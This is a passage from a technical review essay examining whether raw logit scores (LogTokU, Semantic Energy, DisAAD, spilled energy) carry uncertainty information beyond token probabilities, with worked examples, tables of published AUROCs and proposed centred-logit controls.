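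Ma and colleagues concede much of this at the end of the *Semantic Energy* paper. They write that logits resemble energies only through "implicit constraints arising from network initialization and regularization during training", because the training loss doesn't fix the level of the logits. They suggest that models may need a different training loss to represent their own uncertainty more precisely. Their position is more cautious than that of the LogTokU paper, which shares several authors and derives the meaning of the logits from cross-entropy itself.

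### The missing controls

The experiments in Semantic Energy compared its score only with semantic entropy. They left out the simplest alternative, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which also varies between questions on which all the responses agree.

Scores based only on log-probabilities can also beat semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts, responses and labels. On question answering with Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 58.96%, while perplexity, which depends only on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, reached 66.64%. That lead of 7.7 points is larger than the 4.5 and 5.2 points by which Semantic Energy beat semantic entropy with the same model. The questions and sampling differed from those in the Semantic Energy tests, so we can't conclude that perplexity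 would beat Semantic Energy. But beating semantic entropy isn't enough to show that raw logits contain something that log-probabilities lack. OpenHalDet doesn't settle that question either, because it didn't test any raw-logit scores.

A log-probability baseline would still leave a question open. From the equations in earlier sections, the raw logit of the token that the model wrote, token i, is

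z_i = log p_i + log K + KL(u||p) + offset,

where K is now the size of the vocabulary. The average of KL(u||p) over a response is self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues found to be higher on average for correct answers to mathematics problems. A raw-logit score could therefore beat a log-probability score because it includes the divergence, even if the offset were pure noise.

To test whether the offset matters, one can subtract the mean logit at every position and recompute the score. For example, if the two largest logits are 20 and 18 and the mean over the vocabulary is 5, the centred logits are 15 and 13. Adding ten to every logit leaves these centred values unchanged, so EU is 2 / (16 + 14), or 0.067, in both cases. If LogTokU kept its AUROC of 71.78% on LLaMA2-7B after centring, the offset would be unnecessary. If its AUROC fell to the 64.30% that entropy achieved, the offset would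 explain its advantage over entropy.

The test takes almost no extra computation for anyone who already has the logits. It also avoids a problem with comparing probes on raw and centred logits, which is that a probe can learn to reconstruct the offset from the other logits. LogTokU and Semantic Energy are fixed formulas, so they can't do this. Neither the LogTokU paper nor the *Semantic Energy* paper reports the test. Centring is already standard practice in other work. For example, *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), a study of instability in models' reasoning, removes the common constant before measuring how far the logits have moved.

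### Ranking scientific hypotheses

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, August 2026) comes closer to supplying the missing control. The experiment tested whether language models can recognise the hypothesis that a scientific paper pursued. For each of 1,323 papers in 12 disciplines, a model read the background and the research question, followed by one of 16 candidate hypotheses. One of the 16 was the paper's own, so random guessing would succeed 6% of the time.

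Each candidate received two scores, the average log-probability of its tokens and the average raw logit of the same tokens. The scores differ only in the log-sum-exp at each position. The table shows how often each score ranked the paper's own hypothesis first.

| Model | Log-probability | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% |
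| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% |
| Phi-4 | 32.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| All seven models | 33.1% | 32.8% |

Over all seven models together, the two scores were equally good, but the raw logit did better on three and worse on four, sometimes by a lot. It was about 8 points worse on both Phi-4 and Gemma 4, although Rajwal and colleagues describe the two scores as roughly comparable for those models. Each gap is as large as the raw logit's gain on Mistral 7B and well outside the margin of error.

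For Gemma 2, the raw logit did slightly worse than chance, placing the paper's own hypothesis above a given alternative only 45.8% of the time. They conjecture that this is because Gemma 2's soft cap compresses the raw logits, and point out that Gemma 4, without the same cap, did better. This explanation is doubtful, because Kadav and colleagues had to allow for a soft cap in Gemma 4 as well.

The models' rankings also agreed much less with one another when they were based on raw logits. All seven models ranked the right hypothesis first for 167 papers by log-probability, but for only 3 papers by raw logit. The effect of the log-sum-exp ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 22, which is easier to explain if the log-sum-exp depends on accidents of each model's training. If it measured how much relevant evidence lay behind a prediction, we might expect it to help most models, since they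 were trained on broadly similar text.

The result for Llama 3.2 1B is still striking. It was the best of all 14 combinations of model and score, and far above the 16.6% that OpenAI's GPT-5 achieved when asked to rank the candidates in a single prompt. In that small model, the log-sum-exp clearly carries information about which hypothesis is genuine. We can't tell whether the information lies in the offset or in the divergence, because the experiment didn't include centred logits. The information also may not be about science, because experts wrote the real hypotheses, and Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that these may simply be more fluent than the alternatives.

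### Raw logits from a stand-in model

Other researchers have adopted LogTokU. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses it for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into actions, aiming to recognise when a robot should ask for help. It repeats the claim that softmax loses information about the evidence in the logits.

LogTokU can't be applied directly to most commercial models because their logits are hidden. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, which shares two authors with the LogTokU paper, proposes using a small proxy model instead. Its method, DisAAD, collects about a thousand responses from the hidden model and trains the proxy to imitate them. It also trains a second network to distinguish the two models' responses, which pushes the proxy to imitate more closely. DisAAD then runs an answer from the hidden model through the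 proxy and applies LogTokU's formula to the proxy's logits to get a reliability score.

DisAAD replaces negative logits with zero, so (0, −2) becomes (0, 0) and its epistemic uncertainty (EU) becomes 1, the highest value. This prevents invalid parameters, but EU still depends on the constant added to the logits. Adding 20 to both logits in (0, −2) gives (20, 18), which has the same softmax probabilities but an EU of 0.05.

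With GPT-4 as the hidden model, DisAAD had an AUROC of 80.8% on TruthfulQA, compared with 66.1% for the best competing method that needed no access to GPT-4's internals. The next table compares DisAAD with entropy, presumably computed on the same proxy because GPT-4's own distributions were unavailable. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

| Hidden model | TruthfulQA, entropy and DisAAD | BioASQ, entropy and DisAAD | TriviaQA, entropy and DisAAD |
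|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 75.3%, 80.2% | 67.6%, 70.5% | 58.1%, 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.2%, 74.8% | 68.7%, 65.7% | 71.3%, 69.4% |
| GPT-4 | 73.7%, 80.8% | 68.6%, 69.9% | 68.4%, 68.9% |

For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, DisAAD leads its competitors by 15 points and leads entropy computed on the proxy by about half as much. The raw-logit formula did better than entropy in seven of the nine cases and worse in the other two. Its advantage was largest on TruthfulQA, which Ma and colleagues also used, and much smaller or negative on most of the other benchmarks.

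LogTokU's lead over entropy was also uneven on the models' own logits, but there it was largest on TriviaQA, at 5.1 points for LLaMA2-70B and 8.6 for Qwen3-32B. On TruthfulQA it was 4.9 points for LLaMA2-70B and 0.1 for Qwen3-32B, and on BioASQ entropy was slightly ahead for both models.

Another result casts doubt on whether the score measures GPT-4's own evidence. An ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that wasn't trained on GPT-4's responses scored GPT-4's TruthfulQA answers with an AUROC of 77.8%, only 3 points below the trained proxy. That model's logits can't reflect how often a question appeared in GPT-4's training data. The score probably works mainly because some questions are hard for most models, or because wrong answers tend to read differently from right ones. Both are useful clues to whether an answer is correct, but they aren't the evidence strength that the theory describes.

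### Rivals that don't use the offset

Some recent scores use the probabilities more fully instead of returning to the logits. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, introduced in May 2026, starts with the entropy at each token of a response. It takes the average and the largest of these values and converts each into a percentile, using a reference collection of token entropies. Writing F for that conversion,

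CES = √(F(average entropy) × F(largest entropy)).

If the average entropy is at the 70th percentile and the largest is at the 90th, CES is √(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.79. A high value suggests a wrong answer. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the entropy, so it doesn't change CES either.

Villani and colleagues tested CES on ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 responses for each of the 80 combinations. The version that needs no labelled answers outperformed the other method in 66.8% of its comparisons with 16 alternatives. Its average rank was 6.29, close to the best average of 6.16. CES needs only one response, while several of the leading methods need repeated sampling. Four of the ten models were OpenAI models available only through a commercial interface, where a raw-logit score couldn't be computed.

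CES is a modest detector, with AUROCs from 57% to 79% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 62% to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. On many of the question sets, its AUROC was within a percentage point of that of plain average entropy. The reference collection came from the same responses that the test used, so performance on new responses could be lower. The 16 methods compared with CES didn't include LogTokU or Semantic Energy, so the results don't rank the two approaches.

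*The First Token Knows* (2026) proposes an even simpler score. It takes the 100 largest probabilities at the answer's first token that carries content and rescales them to add up to one. The score is one minus the ratio of their entropy to log 100, so it is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely.

A score that doesn't depend on the offset can still work poorly. *UT-ACA* (2026) tested two such scores for identifying individual unreliable tokens written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap between the two largest logits and the standard deviation of the ten largest. The gap performed close to chance, and the standard deviation missed most of the unreliable tokens. A detector trained on hidden states reached a mean accuracy of 70.85%.

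Villani and colleagues acknowledge that CES cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one when both produce the same token entropies, which can happen when the model learned the error from its training text. Semantic Energy targets a similar kind of confident, repeated error. Its 66.7% on unanimous CSQA answers would show that the offset helps with such errors only if it beat the figure for the same score computed from centred logits.

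## Spilled energy: comparing raw logits across generation steps

Spilled energy is a score for detecting wrong answers that compares the raw logits of two successive steps. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) argues that two numbers a model computes at successive steps should be equal, and treats a gap between them as a sign of error. The method needs no training, but each number contains its own step's offset, and cross-entropy does not tie one step's offset to the next.

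### Two numbers from neighbouring steps

Suppose a model has read "The capital of Italy is" and writes "Rome". The first number is the raw logit of "Rome" at that step. The model then reads "Rome" and computes logits for the token after it. The second number is the log-sum-exp of these new logits. Writing x_t for the token produced at step t and z_t for the logits at that step,

spilled energy = (logit of x_t in z_t) − LSE(z_{t+1}).

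The paper's definition contains two expressions with opposite signs. The one written in energies equals the log-sum-exp minus the logit, and the one written in logits is the formula above. In the slides for their talk at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Minut and colleagues also use the formula above and interpret a large positive gap as a likely error.

A second score, marginal energy, is −LSE(z_{t+1}) alone. It is the energy score from image classification, applied to the step after the token.

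### The argument for a gap of zero

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of "Rome" in this context is P(context, Rome) / P(context). The probability of a full stop after "Rome" is P(context, Rome, full stop) / P(context, Rome). When we multiply the two, P(context, Rome) cancels.

Softmax also produces a fraction: one exponentiated logit divided by the sum of all of them. Minut and colleagues match the numerators and denominators of the two kinds of fraction. The softmax numerator at the first step and the denominator at the second would then both represent P(context, Rome), so the logit for Rome at the first step should equal the log-sum-exp at the second. They observe that neither the architecture nor the loss enforces this.

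But equal fractions can have different numerators and denominators, as 1/2 and 3/6 do. *What does a language model model?*, a blog post about the paper, interprets the numerator and denominator differently. It takes the exponentiated logit to represent the probability of the next token alone, multiplied by a constant specific to that step. The denominator then represents a total probability of one, multiplied by the same constant, so there is no reason to expect it to match anything at the previous step.

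An appendix to the paper proves that two normalising constants are equal, but the proof assumes that exponentiated logits are proportional to the probabilities of whole sequences, which is the point in dispute. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), ordinary language models instead fit the chain-rule conditionals, and such a model "gives the global energy up".

In another appendix, Minut and colleagues show that at infinite temperature, where every logit becomes zero and every token is equally likely, spilled energy is −log K for a vocabulary of K tokens, or −10.8 with GPT-2's vocabulary. Such a model obeys the chain rule perfectly despite its nonzero spilled energy, so this is a counterexample, though they don't present it as one.

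### Setting the gap by choosing offsets

A logit is its token's log-probability plus the log-sum-exp of its step, so

spilled energy = log p(x_t) + LSE(z_t) − LSE(z_{t+1}).

Adding ten to every logit at step t raises the gap by ten, and adding ten to every logit at step t + 1 lowers it by ten, but neither change affects any probability.

Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2, with logits of 5.00 and 3.75. The log-sum-exp at the next step is 4.00 after "Rome" and 1.00 after "Sydney". The table shows the gap for these logits and for two other offsets.

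| Offsets | Logit of "Rome" | Next log-sum-exp | Gap | Logit of "Sydney" | Next log-sum-exp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| Log-probabilities at every step | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Matched step by step | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |

In the first row, "Sydney" has the larger gap and looks like the error. In the second, every log-sum-exp is zero, so the gap is the token's log-probability (or minus the log-probability, with the opposite sign convention), and "Rome" has the larger gap. In the third, we add 1.00 to all the logits after "Rome" and 2.75 to all the logits after "Sydney", which makes both gaps zero. Continuing from left to right makes every gap in every possible text zero, because each context has only one context directly before it. In all three rows, the model generates the same text with the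 same probabilities, including its errors.

A real network may not be able to produce the second and third rows by itself. Self-normalised models only approximate the second. The third would require the log-sum-exp to fall at each step by the token's negative log-probability. If that averaged 2 per token, the log-sum-exp would have to fall by 2,000 over a thousand tokens. Final normalisation keeps the hidden state close to a fixed length, which limits how large the logits can get in either direction. Software that receives the logits could still produce either row exactly by adding the same number to all of them at each step.

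So a nonzero gap doesn't show that a model has violated the chain rule. It could still be a useful clue to errors, if the offsets that training happens to produce differ between right and wrong answers. Splitting each log-sum-exp into the offset, log K and the divergence KL(u||p) gives

spilled energy = log p(x_t) + (change in offset) + (change in divergence),

where each change is the value at step t minus the value at step t + 1. Only the change in offset is missing from the probabilities. With centred logits, it vanishes, and anyone with the full distributions at both steps can compute the rest.

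### Sums with planted errors

The first experiment used sums of 13-digit numbers. Minut and colleagues gave Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters both correct answers and answers with a random error. The error was between 1,000 and 10,000 in the easy version, 100 and 1,000 in the medium one, and 1 and 10 in the hard one.

Wrong sums had higher spilled energy than correct ones at all three sizes of error. Spilled energy also separated the two groups better than the raw logit did, especially when the errors were small.

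The result is hard to interpret. A wrong digit is usually improbable, so its logit is lower, and with the sign in the slides, a lower logit means lower spilled energy. Wrong sums could then score higher only if the next log-sum-exp fell by even more. Alternatively, the experiment may have used the opposite sign, in which case the digit's low probability alone could explain the result. An ordinary log-probability might then catch the planted errors just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

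### Nine benchmarks

The main experiment covered nine sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and tests of pronoun resolution. The table gives average AUROCs. In the p(true) method, the model judges whether its own answer is true. The probes, from Orgad and colleagues, need labelled answers. For marginal energy, the table gives the result for the better of two ways of combining the tokens of an answer.

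| Model | p(true) | Raw logit | Probes | Marginal energy | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-Instruct | 51.29% | 54.62% | 64.16% | 65.72% | 73.16% |
| LLaMA-3 base | 54.90% | 56.89% | 62.84% | 59.36% | 68.69% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 55.88% | 63.44% | 65.56% | 71.12% | 77.49% |
| Mistral base | 51.36% | 49.51% | 62.11% | 77.19% | 73.94% |

Spilled energy did best on three of the four models. On base Mistral, marginal energy, which uses a single step, did better, so comparing two steps brought no benefit. Marginal energy also did better on the smaller of two Gemma models, averaging 72.77% against 68.67% for spilled energy. On the larger one, spilled energy averaged 75.89% and marginal energy 73.33%.

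The averages hide large differences between tasks. With LLaMA-3-Instruct, spilled energy reached 87% on TriviaQA and 89% on questions about films, but only 55% on Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 48% on film reviews. With base LLaMA-3, it reached 99.97% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A score that close to perfect suggests it may have been detecting something besides correctness, perhaps the form of the answer.

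Each probe average combines results from probes trained on the same question set they were tested on with results from probes trained on the other eight sets. For LLaMA-3-Instruct, probes average 86% when the training and test sets match and 61% when they differ. Spilled energy, at 73%, is therefore a better choice than a probe trained on a different set, but on average a worse choice than one trained on the same set. It did beat the matching probe on four of the nine sets, all four of which consist of factual questions.

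### Finding the answer and combining its tokens

Spilled energy works well only on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome". Across the four models in the table, restricting the score to these tokens raised the average AUROC to 73.32%, which Minut and colleagues report as a 24% increase. Over the whole response, spilled energy was therefore no better than chance if they mean percentage points, or reached about 59% if they mean a relative increase. They report false alarms on punctuation and on words that begin a sentence, where many continuations are plausible.

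For open-ended questions, a second language model had to find the answer in the response. It succeeded in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the questions, and the reported results exclude the rest. The method needs no training, but it does need this extra model.

When an answer has several tokens, the method also has to combine their scores into one. Taking the lowest score worked best for spilled energy. With LLaMA-3-Instruct, taking the highest instead reduced the average AUROC from 73.16% to 50.07%.

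Choosing between the lowest and highest score seems to change more than which token's score is used. A one-token answer has the same lowest and highest score, so both rules should give the same AUROC. But on the film reviews, which a model labels as positive or negative, the two AUROCs add up to 100%. For marginal energy with LLaMA-3-Instruct, they are 14.37% and 85.63%. These answers probably had one token, and the experiment probably treated low values as a sign of error under one rule and high values under the other.

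Choosing a rule therefore also means deciding whether high or low scores indicate an error. For marginal energy, taking the highest score worked better with the LLaMA and Gemma models, and taking the lowest worked better with the Mistral models. A user without labelled answers wouldn't know which rule to pick.

The raw-logit baseline in the table uses the highest score, whereas spilled energy uses the lowest. An appendix also tests the lowest raw logit, but only for base LLaMA-3, where it averaged 72.57% and beat spilled energy's 68.69%. This figure is missing for the other models, so their raw-logit baselines may also be too weak.

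### The missing log-probability

Neither the main results nor the appendices compare spilled energy with the log-probability of the answer's tokens. This is the most important omission, because the log-probability is one of the terms in spilled energy and doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logits.

*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tested detection methods that need only one response, and its lowest-token-probability baseline was usually a better detector than an energy score based on the log-sum-exp. The experiment didn't test the gap between two generation steps.

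*What does a language model model?* suggests why spilled energy might work even if its premise is wrong. In contexts like those in the training text, training raises the logit of the next token and lowers the others, which makes the log-sum-exp large. In a bizarre context, such as one created by a wrong token, training hasn't pushed the logits apart in this way, so they may stay close together. The log-sum-exp would then fall after an error, and the gap would grow.

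This is plausible, but it doesn't require the offset. As with image classifiers, the log-sum-exp can rise only because the divergence rises, and the probabilities determine the divergence. Recomputing spilled energy from centred logits would show how much of its performance comes from the divergence.

### Logits as action values

A more favourable interpretation comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn rewards. For a language model, the state s is the text so far and an action a is the next token. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from writing that token and continuing well. In a "soft" version of the theory, which also rewards some randomness, the best policy is the softmax of the action values. The value of a state, V(s), is their log-sum-exp. The two are linked by a Bellman equation,

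Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s followed by a),

where r is the immediate reward for the token. If raw logits were action values, spilled energy would be exactly r.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) derive this formula from the chain rule in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. They prove a one-to-one mapping between functions that score the next token and functions that assign a reward to each token of a response. In this mapping, the gap is the reward, which need not be zero. They checked the theory on very small synthetic models. For realistic models, they note that the function producing the logits has a hard task because it must account for all possible continuations while looking only at earlier text.

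In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to extract what they call an endogenous reward from a finished language model. They treat a high value as a sign of a good response, whereas in the slides on spilled energy it is a sign of a likely error.

Li and colleagues start from a method that infers action values from examples of an expert's behaviour. Its objective is the same as that of next-token training, so a trained model's logits are one solution. Adding a different constant to the logits in each context gives an equally good solution with different rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour isn't enough to recover the true reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and concludes that the logits "are inherently the soft Q-functions", because the two problems have the same set of optimal solutions. But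 that set includes every choice of constants, so it can't show that a trained model's logits have the meaningful ones.

Over a whole response, most of the ambiguity cancels because each intermediate log-sum-exp appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Li and colleagues find that the rewards add up to the response's log-probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Ranking several responses to one prompt by total reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by log-probability. The offsets can still matter for a single token, and spilled energy uses them at that level.

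*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) states the general result more carefully, saying that a language model is an optimal soft action-value function "under some reward". Its proof chooses the reward to fit the logits, and a suitable reward exists for any offsets. The result therefore gives no reason to think that an ordinary model's logits predict anything useful. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) nevertheless refers to a pretrained model's logits as its implicit action values.

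Other methods train the logits to have this meaning. *ShiQ* (2025) introduces a loss that makes them satisfy a Bellman equation, and *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) also uses them as action values during training. Earlier, *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) defined an energy from the degree of freedom that softmax ignores and added a training procedure for it. Losses like these can constrain the offset, unlike cross-entropy or reinforcement learning losses that use only the model's output probabilities.

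### Testing for a value estimate

Training might still accidentally produce offsets that track future success. Suppose the only reward comes at the end, for a correct answer. Under the Bellman equation, the logit of every earlier token should then equal the log-sum-exp at the next step, as Minut and colleagues propose. A positive gap would mean that the model's estimate of future success fell after it wrote the token, which is a reasonable sign of a mistake.

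A little evidence links the log-sum-exp to outcomes. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) measured it with a 3-billion-parameter model playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The average energy of the tokens that stated a move had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how much the rewards varied between attempts. The average energy of the reasoning tokens, or of the full response, had no clear correlation with it. This result concerns the spread of rewards rather than their expected level, and the correlation could come from the divergence instead of the offset.

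*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the value of a partial answer as the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. The paper uses this definition to identify neurons that predict this chance, but it would also allow a more direct test of the offset. A researcher could stop a model partway through a thousand answers, let it finish each one 50 times, and record the share of correct endings for each. If the offset carries a value estimate, using it alongside the log-probabilities and the divergence should improve predictions of that share on new questions.

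The improvement would also have to appear with the same sign in several separately trained models, since the optimizer and the starting weights both affect the mean unembedding vector. A model trained with a Bellman loss would be a useful comparison, because there we have reason to expect the offset to predict success.
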